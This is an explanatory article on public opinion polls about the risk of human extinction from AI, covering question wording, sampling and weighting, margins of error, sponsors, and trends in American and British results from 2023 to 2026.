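# Public opinion polls on the risk of human extinction from AI

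## What these polls ask and how they are run

Since the spring of 2023, polling companies have regularly asked members of the public, mostly in the United States and Britain, whether artificial intelligence might cause human extinction. The worry began among AI researchers and philosophers, some of whom argue that a system much more capable than people could escape human control, or that someone could use one to design a weapon that kills everyone. It reached a wide audience after OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022. In March 2023, more than 1,000 technology leaders signed an open letter asking for a six-month pause in some AI development. In May, the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published the CAIS statement, a single sentence calling for the risk of extinction from AI to be treated as a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Pollsters took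 up the subject as it made news. *Surveys of US public opinion on AI* (2022), a running catalogue by AI Impacts, listed 45 surveys by January 2024.

Two polls on extinction risk from AI can report very different figures and both be sound, because they ask different questions. In April 2023 Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, had people choose the most likely cause of human extinction from a list, and estimated that 4% of American adults considered it to be AI. That August *Poll Shows Overwhelming Concern About Risks From AI as New Institute Launches*, from the advocacy group Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute (AIPI), reported that 76% of voters saw AI as a possible threat to the existence of the human race. AIPI had asked people how concerned they were and, going by the breakdown that AI Impacts gives, counted everyone who was at least "somewhat concerned".

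### Extinction, catastrophe and loss of control

Some poll questions ask about catastrophe, which can be far less severe than extinction. In AIPI's 2023 survey, 86% of voters thought it at least somewhat likely that AI could accidentally cause a "catastrophic event", which could mean a long blackout or a chemical leak as well as human extinction. Axios' *Exclusive poll* (2023) printed that figure directly below the one about the existence of the human race, where a hurried reader could easily think both measured the same fear.

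The words "threat" and "danger" are even less precise. When Quinnipiac University found in May 2023 that 54% of Americans thought AI posed a danger to humanity, some respondents may have been thinking of mass unemployment or propaganda. The polling firm Public First asked about a "breakdown in human civilization", which survivors might eventually repair. In 2018, GovAI, a research centre in Oxford, gave respondents the option of an "extremely bad" outcome, which included human extinction among other things. Twelve percent chose it, but it is unclear how many of them meant extinction.

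In August 2023 Axios and the pollster Morning Consult asked whether AI would pass a threshold beyond which humans could not take back control, and 65% answered "definitely" or "probably". A person can believe humans will lose control of AI and still expect humanity to survive, perhaps in poor circumstances.

The slang term p(doom) is similarly ambiguous. A person's p(doom) is the probability they give to AI causing a catastrophe, often but not always human extinction. *Polls and surveys*, a page by PauseAI, a group that campaigns to halt the development of the most powerful AI, describes one survey of AI researchers as being about "really bad outcomes (such as human extinction)" and the following year's simply as giving an average p(doom). Anyone comparing two people's p(doom), or comparing one with a poll, needs to know what each person counted as doom and by what date.

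### Five ways of asking

Suppose a woman thinks there is a 2% chance that AI will cause human extinction by 2100, and finds this alarming. How a poll records her view depends on which of five kinds of question it asks.

A **concern question** asks how concerned or worried someone is. YouGov (2026) used the wording "How concerned, if at all, are you" about the possibility of AI causing "the end of the human race on Earth". A woman who puts the chance of this at 2% might answer "very concerned", and a headline might group her with everyone who said "somewhat". Her answer reveals almost nothing about how probable she thinks extinction is. Rethink Priorities pointed out that people may take an earlier version of this question to be about how probable the outcome is, how bad it would be, or how anxious they feel. Rethink Priorities instead asked how much people worried about AI's negative effects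 in their daily lives, and most worried little or not at all. The same woman might well give that answer too, if she has a job and children to think about.

In a **likelihood question**, respondents judge a probability in words. In April 2023 YouGov asked people how likely AI was to end the human race, without setting a deadline. Rethink Priorities asked about extinction within 10 years and within 50, on a scale that began at "not at all likely". A respondent who picks an answer like "only slightly likely" is among the sceptics. Someone who answers "somewhat likely" takes the possibility seriously but hasn't given a number, and the phrase can mean 10% to one person and 60% to another. If the pollster sets no deadline, respondents may also be thinking of the very distant future.

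Asking for a **numerical estimate** avoids the vagueness of words. In June 2023 Rethink Priorities asked for the percentage chance that AI would lead to "the extinction of humanity by the year 2100". A respondent who believes the chance is 2% can say so. Any answer above zero admits some chance, so the pollster cannot count the people who said "yes". But the apparent precision can mislead. Rethink Priorities warned that people who give a probability may not grasp what it implies, and that their answers could be very susceptible to the phrasing and the options offered. Public First, for instance, gave respondents six options, of which 1% was the third-lowest.

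The **ranking question** asks people to pick the most likely causes of extinction from a list. Rethink Priorities asked "Which of the following do you think is most likely to cause human extinction?" and allowed one choice. Someone who is alarmed about AI but thinks nuclear war is a likelier cause would choose nuclear war, and the poll would not record their concern about AI. AI could be the second choice of half the country and still look negligible, a limitation that Rethink Priorities acknowledged when readers discussed the result. YouGov (2025) let people select up to three causes, so that person could choose both. Ranking questions can also overstate concern about AI, because someone who thinks extinction is practically impossible can still pick AI as the least far-fetched cause.

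An **open question** asks people to answer in their own words, without giving them a list or mentioning AI. In the summer of 2024, Rethink Priorities asked 1,452 adults in Britain to write down three things "most likely to lead to the extinction of humanity in the next 100 years". The researchers used a language model to sort the replies into categories and checked the sorting by hand. Someone who has AI on their mind will probably name it. Their answer shows that they thought of it unaided, but not how likely they think it is to cause extinction. Fewer people name AI this way than choose it when a pollster lists it. Rethink Priorities guessed that the idea may not occur to people until someone suggests it, or that it may occur to them but they fear looking silly.

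A person with the same opinion throughout would answer yes to the first of these questions, no to the second and 2 to the third, and would probably answer no to the fourth and yes to the fifth. Two polls of the same people could therefore differ by tens of percentage points because they ask different questions.

### Who answers

Most polls on AI and extinction are conducted online, and many draw respondents from an opt-in panel, a pool of people who have signed up to take surveys. YouGov maintains its own panel, while Rethink Priorities recruits through Prolific, a commercial one. People who join these panels are not representative of the country's population, so pollsters try to correct for this both when they choose respondents and after the survey.

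For its April 2023 poll, YouGov chose respondents by sample matching. It drew a random sample of people from the American Community Survey, the Census Bureau's yearly survey of households, to get a target group with the right mix of ages, races, regions and levels of schooling. It then looked in its panel for somebody who resembled each person in the target group. After the interviews, YouGov weights the responses, counting some respondents more than others so that the sample matches the population. In its 2026 poll the weights ran from 0.051 to 5.017, so the respondent with the highest weight counted nearly a hundred times as much as the one with the lowest. Rethink Priorities uses a statistical model for the same purpose. The model estimates how answers vary with age, sex, race, income, education, party and place, predicts the answer of each kind of person, and averages the predictions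 in proportion to how many such people live in the United States.

Weighting cannot correct for a trait that nobody measured. If people who enjoy online surveys think differently about AI from others of the same age, education and politics, the results will still be biased. Rethink Priorities checked one possible source of bias, how often people use the internet, and found that adjusting for it changed the results little. Where infrequent users did differ, they tended to be more concerned. Online polls also cannot reach people who never go online, who made up about 7% of American adults in 2021.

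Organisers of a probability-based panel invite people by random draw, which avoids the problem of volunteers. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center, reports two surveys on such a panel, but neither asked about extinction.

"Americans" in a headline can also mean different groups. YouGov's first poll of April 2023 covered adults, and its second covered adult citizens, which leaves out foreign residents. AIPI's 76% came from registered voters, according to The Hill's *Majority of Americans are concerned about rapidly developing AI*, so it also leaves out citizens who aren't registered. AIPI's *AI Toplines* (2026) covers likely voters, 95% of whom said they had voted in 2024, an election in which fewer than two thirds of eligible Americans voted. Voters are on average older and better educated than other adults, so a figure for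 voters may be wrong for the country as a whole.

### The margin of error

The margin of error is the range within which a poll's figure would usually fall through sampling chance alone. "Usually" means in 95 samples out of 100. For a simple random sample the margin is widest when opinion splits evenly, and pollsters normally quote that worst case. YouGov interviewed 1,099 people between 31 March and 2 April 2026, which gives

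1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 1,099) ≈ 0.030, or 3.0 points.

Weighting makes the result less certain, because a few heavily weighted people can swing it. The usual correction multiplies the margin by the square root of one plus the square of the weights' standard deviation, a measure of how widely they spread around their average of one. YouGov reports a standard deviation of 0.809:

3.0 × √(1 + 0.809²) ≈ 3.0 × 1.29 ≈ 3.8 points.

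That is the margin YouGov published. The 1,099 interviews carry about as much information as 664 equally weighted ones. The margin is much larger for smaller groups. The poll included 209 people aged 65 or over, and if their weights vary about as much as everyone else's, the margin for them alone is close to 9 points.

Not all pollsters adjust the margin of error for weights. YouGov's April 2023 poll of 1,000 citizens had a reported margin of about 3%, roughly what the formula gives without that adjustment. Its smaller margin therefore does not mean that the poll was more precise. The formula also assumes random sampling, which an opt-in panel does not provide, so the margin it gives is better read as a minimum.

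Much of what can go wrong in a poll, most obviously the wording of questions, lies outside the calculation. In January 2023 Monmouth University found that 9% of Americans expected AI to do more good than harm. Rethink Priorities asked a similar question in April and got 48%. Its researchers could not fully explain the gap, but they noted that Monmouth had described AI as "computers that can think for themselves", and that their own question had offered more gradations of good and harm. Wording made less difference when YouGov randomly gave people one of three versions of a question about pausing AI development, with support at 57%, 61% and 60%.

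Earlier questions can affect the answers to later ones, which pollsters call an order effect. In YouGov's published 2026 questionnaire, the extinction question comes last, after questions about fifteen possible harms from AI and about the use of deadly force. Another 55 questions were not reported, so outsiders cannot know everything respondents had been asked beforehand. The effect may be small. When YouGov rearranged its questions in April 2023, the answers hardly changed.

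Some people answer poll questions without a settled view. Rethink Priorities calls such answers "pseudo-opinions" and acknowledged that its own questions might be collecting some. The Annenberg Public Policy Center asked 1,241 people twice, about four months apart, whether AI's impact on the United States would be good or bad. The share expecting a negative impact fell by about two percentage points, which could easily be due to chance, but individuals' answers changed more. The correlation between their first and second answers was 0.64, where 1 would mean a perfect match in pattern and 0 no relation. Some of them must have changed their minds, and others probably made up an answer on the spot.

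Some respondents will agree with nearly anything. In *US public opinion on AI, September 2023* (2023), AI Impacts suspects that their share is fairly high in surveys on AI. Three such surveys had found that 6%, 10% and 22% of people said AI was already smarter than humans. This noise matters most when the reported percentage is small.

### Who commissions the polls

News organisations such as Reuters, Fox News and Axios pay for some of these polls, and universities such as Monmouth and Quinnipiac run others. YouGov publishes some of its own. The rest come largely from research and advocacy groups, and readers can mistake the company that did the fieldwork for the sponsor. YouGov, for example, also did the interviewing for AIPI's first survey. The fieldwork company's methods determine who answers, while the sponsor has a say in the questions and in which results go into the press release.

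AI Impacts cautions readers about several sponsors. It calls AIPI a "pro-caution advocacy organization" and notes that Rethink Priorities may have an agenda and might not release every survey it runs. Rethink Priorities describes itself as independent and non-partisan in Elsey and Moss (2023), *US public opinion of AI policy and risk*. Its 4% figure counts somewhat in its favour, because a campaigner against AI would be unlikely to choose to publish it.

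AIPI's launch announcement spoke of using public feeling to "pressure lawmakers to take action". It also reported answers about concern as what voters "believe", a verb that Axios repeated. The group's June 2026 survey shows how much a sponsor's phrasing might affect results. In a single item, 84% of likely voters agreed that "there is a serious risk of losing control of these systems" and that Congress should deal with it. A person who doubted the risk but favored congressional oversight had no way to say so. Two more one-sided statements, on proving control before building smarter-than-human AI and on a guaranteed "off switch", drew 82% and 86% agreement. Six policy questions in the same survey that gave the case for and against drew between 55% and 70% support. The questions covered different subjects, so phrasing alone cannot explain the gap.

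## Concern and likelihood: answers given in words

### YouGov's concern question since 2023

YouGov has asked Americans the same question about concern for three years, so its results are the best record of whether opinion has changed. On 3 April 2023, soon after the open letter calling for a pause, YouGov asked 20,810 adults how concerned they were that AI "will cause the end of the human race on Earth", and 46% were very or somewhat concerned. YouGov asked again that November. MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI* gives a lower figure from the end of 2024, and the later results come from YouGov (2025) and the YouGov survey of spring 2026.

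| Date | Respondents | Very concerned | Somewhat concerned | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 April 2023 | 20,810 adults | 19% | 27% | 46% |
| 7–11 April 2023 | 1,000 adult citizens | 18% | 28% | 46% |
| 20 November 2023 | 1,989 adults | 18% | 25% | 43% |
| 27 November–3 December 2024 | 1,110 adults | – | – | 36% |
| March 2025 | – | – | – | 37% |
| 27–30 June 2025 | 1,112 adult citizens | 16% | 27% | 43% |
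| 31 March–2 April 2026 | 1,099 adult citizens | 18% | 27% | 45% |

YouGov reported the move from 37% to 43% in 2025 as an increase, but it is a close call. A difference between two polls has a larger margin of error than either poll alone, because both can be off. YouGov gives a margin of about 4 points for June. If the March poll was about the same size, the margin for the difference is

√(4² + 4²) ≈ 5.7 points.

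A rise of 6 points only just exceeds that. YouGov also rounds its figures, so the rise could have been anywhere from 5 to 7 points.

The neighbouring polls make it more likely that the change was real. The two polls from the winter of 2024–25 average 36.5%, and the next two average 44%. Each pair covers roughly 2,200 people, which lowers the margin of error for the difference to about 4 points, less than the 7.5-point gap. Concern probably fell during 2024 and recovered by mid-2025. Over the whole three years, though, it hardly changed, even as AI became far more capable.

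The share of people who said they were not sure rose from 13% in the first poll to 18% in April 2026. Among those who gave a view, the share who were concerned was almost unchanged, at 53% in April 2023 and 54% in April 2026.

### Did the earlier questions produce the 46%?

YouGov's first poll had three questions, and the extinction question came last. The first was whether AI would overtake human intelligence. The second was about the proposed pause and quoted the open letter's warning of "profound risks to society and humanity", so respondents read this warning just before the question about the end of the human race. After feedback on social media and in the press, YouGov ran a second poll within days to see whether this had affected the answers.

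This time YouGov dropped the question about intelligence and moved the question about a pause to after the extinction questions. It first asked how likely humanity was to end from any cause within 10, 100, 1,000 and a million years, and how much this concerned people. Then it asked about AI alongside eight other possible causes, including nuclear weapons, an asteroid and an alien invasion. Respondents judged how likely AI was to end humanity, and the 10% who answered "impossible" were not asked how concerned they were. The share who were concerned was again 46%, and the research company Conjointly got similar results when it asked the same question.

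So the letter was probably not responsible for most of the concern. But YouGov changed several things at once, and their effects may have cancelled out. Removing the warning and letting people dismiss the idea as impossible should have lowered concern, while opening with a series of questions about the end of humanity could have raised it. An order effect of two or three points would also be too small to detect in a poll of 1,000 people. To isolate the effect of order, YouGov would have had to randomly assign people to different question orders, as it did with the wording of the pause question.

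The share of people AI Impacts counts as not concerned did change, from 40% in the first poll to 47% in the second. Some people who would otherwise have said they were not sure may have chosen the option of calling human extinction from AI impossible.

### More concern about AI than about extinction

In the second poll, YouGov asked about the end of the human race before mentioning any cause, and 43% were at least somewhat concerned. When it asked about particular causes, 46% were concerned about AI and 66% about nuclear weapons. This is odd, because anyone concerned that nuclear weapons could end the human race should also be concerned about the human race ending. The gap for AI is small enough to ignore, but the gap for nuclear weapons is 23 points.

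YouGov called this an example of the conjunction fallacy, which is rating a specific event as more probable than a general one that includes it. For instance, someone might judge that California is more likely to have a flood caused by an earthquake next year than to have any flood at all. The first can't be more likely than the second, because every flood caused by an earthquake is also a flood.

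The label doesn't quite fit, because concern doesn't have to obey the laws of probability. A vivid, specific danger can frighten someone more than an abstract one. People can also reasonably worry about a preventable disaster while accepting that humanity must end eventually. YouGov had just asked about the next million years, which may have put some respondents in that frame of mind. As YouGov noted, the result suggests that naming a cause makes people more likely to say they are concerned. That applies to every poll that asks specifically about AI.

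The answers about likelihood come closer to the real fallacy. Fifty-one percent thought the human race was at least somewhat likely to end within a thousand years, but 70% thought nuclear weapons were at least somewhat likely to end it. The nuclear question had no deadline, so the answers would be consistent if people expected nuclear weapons to end the human race more than a thousand years from now, though probably few had that in mind.

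Between 18 February and 1 March 2026, YouGov asked 2,177 adult citizens how concerned they were that "a technology" would cause the end of the human race. Forty-one percent were concerned. A month later, 45% were concerned about AI, a difference small enough to be chance. The 41% is harder to reconcile with the 66% who were concerned about nuclear weapons in 2023, since nuclear weapons are also a technology. But the survey also covered smartphones, television and social media, and many respondents probably weren't thinking about nuclear weapons.

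### Does "concerned" mean "likely"?

YouGov's second poll asked about both concern and likelihood, so it partly tests Rethink Priorities' objection that people may say they are concerned because extinction would be so bad. For AI, at least, the totals were close. Forty-four percent said AI was at least somewhat likely to end humanity and 46% were concerned that it would, though the two groups may not be the same people.

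Concern about the other causes is also evidence against the objection. It ranged from 66% for nuclear weapons and world war down to 25% for an alien invasion, and people mostly worried less about the causes they thought unlikely. The end of the human race is about equally bad whatever causes it, so all nine causes should have raised similar concern if people were mainly reporting how bad it would be.

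Concern and likelihood nearly matched for AI, and the one large gap was for an act of God. Sixty-two percent thought an act of God was at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity, but only 42% were concerned about it. Some religious people presumably expect such an end and don't dread it.

The 44% would probably have been lower if YouGov had set a deadline. Rethink Priorities, which did, estimated in April 2023 that 9% of Americans thought extinction from AI at least moderately likely within 10 years, and 22% within 50. The deadline may not fully explain these lower figures, because "moderately likely" may be a higher bar than "somewhat likely".

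### From 46% to 76% in three months

AIPI's 76% comes from a July 2023 poll, also conducted by YouGov, three months after YouGov's own poll found 46%. The 30-point gap is more likely to reflect the polls' different answer options than a jump in public fear over those three months.

YouGov's own question had two answers for people who were concerned ("very" and "somewhat") and two for people who weren't ("not very" and "not at all"). AI Impacts lists the options for AIPI's question as "extremely", "very", "somewhat" and "not at all". Three of these express concern, so a mild sceptic had to choose between "somewhat" and "not at all".

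The two sets of answers look much alike if their labels are ignored. The top two options drew 43% in AIPI's survey and 46% in YouGov's first poll, the third drew 33% and 23%, and the bottom option drew 18% and 17%. AIPI labeled the third option "somewhat concerned" and could add it to its total for concern, but YouGov could not because its label was "not very concerned". Some respondents may have paid more attention to an answer's place on the scale than to its wording.

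Other differences may have contributed. AIPI surveyed voters rather than all adults, and fewer of them seem to have been unsure. It also asked about a "threat to the existence of the human race", which AI could pose without ever causing extinction.

AIPI's question about a "catastrophic event" used the same kind of scale, which again had no answer for people who thought a catastrophe unlikely but possible. Its press release gives the share who thought such an event likely as 83% in the opening lines and 86% in the list of findings. In the detailed results, 28% thought it extremely likely, 25% very likely and 33% somewhat likely, which adds up to 86%. No combination of the answers adds up to 83%, so that figure looks like a mistake.

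### "Could" and "likely"

Questions about what AI could do can draw agreement from people who don't expect it to happen, since someone who puts the chance of extinction at one in a thousand can truthfully say that AI could end humanity. A January poll by Monmouth University (2023) found that 55% of Americans were at least somewhat worried that intelligent machines could one day pose a risk to the human race's existence. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that May, according to AI Impacts, 61% said AI's uncontrollable effects could be harmful enough to risk humankind's future. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 73% were concerned about a "potential threat to human survival".

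YouGov also hedges its question by asking about "the possibility" that AI will end the human race. The bigger difference is that "a risk to existence" or "a threat to survival", unlike the end of the human race, covers many situations that humanity would survive. Someone who thinks AI will bring the world close to disaster can worry about the threat and still doubt that it will kill everyone.

That makes it unwise to join these results into a trend. Concern appears to grow quickly from Monmouth's 55% in 2023 to Quinnipiac's 73% in 2026, but not at all from AIPI's 76% to Quinnipiac's 73%. Monmouth's own comparison is sounder because it had asked the same question in 2015, when 44% were worried. Concern rose by 11 points in those eight years, and differences in wording can't explain the rise. Opinions about AI's effect on jobs and everyday life barely changed over the same period.

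Questions about what is likely should be a stricter test, yet their results vary widely too. In October 2025 a Yahoo/YouGov poll found that 53% of Americans thought AI was likely to "destroy humanity". The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reports a survey of 3,008 registered voters between 29 May and 3 June 2026, in which 27% said humanity was likely to go extinct because of AI. (The "could" in the headline is weaker than the "likely" in the result.)

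The share of Americans expecting AI to end humanity is unlikely to have halved in about seven months. YouGov found similar levels of concern before that period (43%) and near the end of it (45%). The choice of words may explain part of the gap. "Extinct" means that nobody is left, but "destroy humanity" could also mean the collapse of civilisation or the loss of whatever makes life human. The samples may explain some of the rest, since voters tend to be older and older Americans are much less concerned about AI extinction. In YouGov's second poll of April 2023, 30% of people aged 65 or over were concerned, compared with 60% of those under 30.

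### The warnings of September 2026

On 8 September 2026 David Coxon, a researcher who had just resigned in protest from the AI company Anthropic, warned that self-improving AI could lead to human extinction. "Do not underestimate the power of this technology," he wrote in a post quoted by Lost Coast Outpost's *POLL! Are You Worried That A.I. Might Kill Us All?* (2026). The Outpost, a local news site in northern California, put the question to its readers the next day. Because the respondents chose themselves, the poll can't measure public opinion, but it does suggest how widely the story had spread. YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* refers to a series of warnings that week. By 15 September, Brumfiel (2026), in *What to make of warnings that AI may pose an existential threat*, was describing fears of AI wiping out humanity as surging.

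Pollsters responded quickly, mostly with newly worded questions. On 10 September YouGov asked people in Britain whether AI ending all human life was a "realistic or unrealistic prospect". One person might call a 2% chance realistic because it could happen, while another might use the word only for something they expect. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reported that about two-thirds of respondents saw a "moderate risk", a term that is no more precise.

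Landymore (2026) wrote in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, an article about a Politico poll, that most Americans accepted AI leaders' claim that the technology could destroy humanity. "Terrified" is much stronger than that, since plenty of people believe a nuclear war could destroy humanity but are not terrified. When Quinnipiac published its 73% figure at the end of the month, Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at the university, said Americans were "much more worried" about people using AI to harm others.

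To find out whether the warnings changed anyone's mind, a pollster would need to ask the same question shortly before and shortly after them. YouGov's concern series comes closest. *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* gives the September results by political ideology. It reports that 61% of liberals were concerned, up from 42% in 2023, while the share of conservatives went from 45% to 44%. Liberals make up roughly a quarter of American adults, so a 19-point rise among them would lift the national figure by about 5 points if nobody else changed. But because the earlier figures are from 2023, liberals may have become more concerned at any time in those three years.

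Some evidence suggests that the political divide is older than the warnings. In AIPI's 2023 survey, 75% of Democrats and 78% of Republicans were concerned about the threat to humanity's existence. When YouGov asked about "a technology" in early 2026, half a year before Coxon resigned, Democrats were ahead of Republicans by 46% to 37%.

The parties also differ over the risks of AI in general. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports a poll for *The Economist* on 18–21 September in which 53% of Democrats called those risks very serious, compared with 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans. Some respondents may have been thinking of lost jobs or deepfakes, so the 24-point gap between Democrats and Republicans does not measure how far they disagree about extinction.

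## Where AI ranks among threats and political issues

People can be concerned about any number of threats at once. When YouGov asked Americans about nine possible causes of human extinction in April 2023, one in ten were at least somewhat concerned about all nine. People can also consider any number of causes likely, and in that poll nuclear weapons, world war and an act of God were each considered likely to end humanity by more people than AI was. Someone who thinks all four are likely may well, without contradicting themselves, leave AI out when asked to name the three likeliest.

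Picking AI from a list is also different from naming it unprompted, and a person can do either without wanting governments to treat AI as a priority.

### Choosing from a list

In April 2023, Rethink Priorities asked 2,444 American adults to choose a single cause of human extinction from a list. It estimated that 42% would choose nuclear war, 27% climate change, 9% an asteroid, 8% a pandemic and 4% AI, which came last of the five named causes. In August 2025, YouGov let 1,128 adult citizens choose up to three causes from a list of eleven. In that poll, 55% chose nuclear war, 34% climate change and 16% "robots / artificial intelligence", which came fifth, just ahead of volcanoes and tsunamis.

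The extra choices could account for all of this apparent fourfold rise in two years. The percentages in YouGov's poll add up to 208, and 10% of respondents said they didn't know, so the others chose about 2.3 causes each. Allowing second and third choices raises the percentages for causes that few people put first. Nuclear war, already the first choice of many, was only 13 points higher in YouGov's poll than in Rethink Priorities'. If one in four of the people who chose AI in 2025 would have put it first, a single-choice question would have given 4% again. YouGov didn't ask them which cause they would put first, so the two polls are equally consistent with a real increase and no increase.

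YouGov has asked Britons the same three-choice question since 2016. YouGov's *There has been a 10pt increase* (2023) reports that the share choosing AI rose from 5% in 2016 to 7% in February 2022 and 17% soon after the CAIS statement appeared. No other cause rose in those last 15 months. But only about one in ten Britons expected an extinction event in their lifetime, no more than before.

A cause's rank also depends on how much people worry about the other causes. Republicans chose AI more often than Democrats in both American polls, by 6% to 3% in 2023 and by 18% to 12% in 2025, but they may not have feared it more. In 2025, 56% of Democrats used one of their choices on climate change, compared with 12% of Republicans. This can't fully explain the gap, since many people left a choice unused. Still, YouGov's question about concern doesn't make people choose among causes, and by September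 2026 liberals were much more likely than conservatives to say they were concerned.

### Naming AI unprompted

From an open question put to 1,452 people in Britain, Rethink Priorities estimated after weighting that 9% of British adults would name AI, about as many as would name natural disasters and far fewer than the 25% who would name an asteroid or some other cosmic event. Rethink Priorities counted answers that mentioned AI or robots as AI, and put replies that said only "technology" in a separate category.

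| Survey | How people answered | AI | Nuclear war or weapons | Climate change | Pandemic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rethink Priorities, US, April 2023 | One choice from a list | 4% | 42% | 27% | 8% |
| YouGov, Britain, 2023 | Up to three from a list | 17% | 55% | 38% | 29% |
| Rethink Priorities, Britain, 2024 | Three in their own words | 9% | 42% | 58% | 37% |
| YouGov, US, August 2025 | Up to three from a list | 16% | 55% | 34% | 26% |

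The two British surveys make the most useful comparison. Almost everyone who answered Rethink Priorities' open question gave three answers, while YouGov's respondents chose an average of about two from a list. That difference alone should have made every cause more common in Rethink Priorities' survey. Climate change was 20 points higher there, but AI was 8 points lower, so a good part of AI's support on lists probably comes from people who would not have named it unprompted.

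The Existential Risk Observatory, a non-profit that tries to raise awareness of existential risks, has repeatedly asked people in the United States to list three events that could cause human extinction within 100 years, in order of probability. The question is open-ended, and the group first asked it before the AI warnings of 2023. Answers such as "robots" and "computers" count as AI, but "technology" does not. The group reports that 7% of respondents named AI in December 2022, 12% in April 2023, 15% in April 2024 and 24% in its most recent survey.

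With 300 respondents in each survey, the margin of error for the latest rise is

1.96 × √((0.15 × 0.85 + 0.24 × 0.76) ÷ 300) ≈ 6.3 points.

The 9-point rise is unlikely to be due to chance, though the 3-point rise between 2023 and 2024 could easily be. The upward trend is more trustworthy than the percentages themselves. The respondents come from Prolific, and Rethink Priorities presented its own weighting and larger sample as improvements on the Observatory's method. People who take online studies for money may also encounter AI more often than other people do, and more often now than in 2022.

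In its write-up, the Observatory calls the method rough, admits that some participants don't take the questions seriously, and says the 24% is not very meaningful by itself. It classes anyone who doesn't name AI as "unaware" of the risk. Readers objected that a person could know the argument well and still consider three other causes more likely. The Observatory agreed this was possible but doubted that it changed the results much.

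### Agreement with the CAIS statement

The CAIS statement reads, "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other ..." In June 2023, days after its release, Rethink Priorities showed the statement to 2,407 American adults and estimated that 59% of the public agreed with it and 26% disagreed. When asked whether they supported or opposed it, 58% supported it and 22% opposed it.

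Most Americans agreed with the statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, though seven weeks earlier hardly any had chosen AI as the most likely cause of extinction. These results are compatible because people can agree with the statement without thinking AI is the biggest danger or giving anything up to reduce the risk. Rethink Priorities cautioned that people who agreed might not support particular policies, and that some who disagreed might still support them.

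Rethink Priorities asked 1,101 new respondents to explain their answers and, in *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*, sorted the replies of the 342 who rejected the statement. Of those 342, 36% said other problems, often climate change, mattered more. One wrote, "It's not nuclear war bad". Others denied that AI would cause extinction (23.4%) or said it was not a threat yet (21.6%). Smaller groups trusted humans to stay in control (8.8%) or pointed to AI's benefits (8.8%), and only 2.9% dismissed the idea as science fiction. Some replies fell under more than one heading. Rethink Priorities' press release *New surveys find that most Americans support AI regulation* (2023) gives 7.9% for the "not yet" group, but that figure counts only people who also cited other priorities.

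Many dissenters, then, were objecting to the statement's grouping of AI with the other threats it named. The share who thought extinction impossible may be higher than 23.4%, though, because the researchers counted only people who said so outright, not those who replied that AI was nothing to worry about. The sample was also small and unweighted, and people's stated reasons are not always their real ones.

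Younger people seem to have objected most to the comparison. Those aged 18 to 24 were the most likely to disagree with the statement, although younger Americans had been more concerned than older ones in YouGov's April poll. Among those who disagreed, 43% of the younger half cited other priorities, compared with 28% of the older half.

British polls show the same willingness to support action on unlikely dangers. In 2023, 64% of Britons told YouGov that the government should make contingency plans for threats from robots and AI, almost four times the share who chose AI as a likely cause of extinction. The gap was even wider for bees in 2022, when YouGov found that 72% wanted plans for bees dying out and 16% thought it one of the most likely causes of human extinction.

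### Belief without priority

People answer differently when AI has to displace something else they care about. In The Argument's survey, where 27% of voters called extinction from AI likely, only 6% put AI among their two most important issues. The Argument adds that 25% of voters thought extinction likely and did not rank AI so highly, which leaves about 2% who did both. From these figures one can work out how much the belief mattered:

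- Among voters who thought extinction likely, about 2 ÷ 27, or 7%, made AI a top issue.
- Among all other voters, about 4 ÷ 73, or 5%, did.

Both results are approximate because of rounding, but expecting AI to end humanity seems to have made almost no difference to whether a voter ranked AI near the top.

Saad (2026), in *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm*, reports that the economy, healthcare and the war with Iran were voters' top priorities that October. A voter could be seriously worried about AI and still choose a candidate based on more pressing issues.

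Campaigners have tried to find out which worries about AI would move people to act. In October 2025, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested 18 short messages, three on each of six themes, on 1,063 Americans for *From Catastrophic to Concrete*. In each of 15 questions, respondents saw four messages picked at random and chose the most and least compelling. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children and then weapons of mass destruction. Extinction came last overall and was last or second-last for most groups, though people aged 18 to 24 ranked it fourth.

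This kind of test ranks messages reliably but reveals little about how persuasive each one is, since a message can finish last and still persuade people. Three messages are also a small sample of what could be said about extinction. A single line about AI as a therapist sharply lowered the average for mental health, and a poorly chosen sentence could have done the same for extinction. The researchers work for organisations with a stake in how campaigns talk about AI, and they measured what people found compelling, not whether anyone later signed a petition.

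Later work has not reversed the result. Engagious' *AI message testing August 2026* (2026) describes a first round of tests of the argument that people should worry about catastrophic risks because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies, had warned of them. Liberals found this argument fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. Respondents supported all six policies in the test whether or not they worried about catastrophe, so a campaign for regulation may not need to persuade people to worry about it. The 73% in the Quinnipiac University Poll of September 2026 is not evidence against the message test, since a question about concern does not make people choose between AI's dangers.

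### Why the belief carries so little weight

Perhaps many people who say AI is likely to cause extinction don't hold that belief firmly. Someone who says "likely" to a pollster and never thinks about it again would have no reason to rank AI above the cost of living, and if most answers were like that, one would expect figures close to the 7% and 5% in The Argument's survey. Rethink Priorities' first poll gives this explanation some support, because people's daily worry about AI was more closely related to expecting it to do more harm than good than to expecting it to cause extinction. But Rethink Priorities also suggested that job losses are easier to picture than extinction, even for people who sincerely believe extinction might happen. The data can't show whether people hold the belief weakly or hold it sincerely but find extinction hard to imagine.

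Timing probably matters too. A fifth of the dissenters from the CAIS statement said AI was not a threat yet, and many seemed to think this meant nobody needed to prepare. Distance alone can't explain AI's low rank, because people readily name climate change, whose worst effects are also decades away. But they can already see floods and fires. Discussing The Argument's poll, Lakshya Jain and Kobe Yank-Jacobs similarly said that the danger stays theoretical until voters notice it in their own lives. Jain compared it to abortion, where polls gave little warning of how hard voters would turn on Republicans after the Supreme Court overturned *Roe v. Wade*. The Argument's poll also found that voters opposed banning automation in most industries. The exceptions were software engineering and manufacturing, where AI is already in use.

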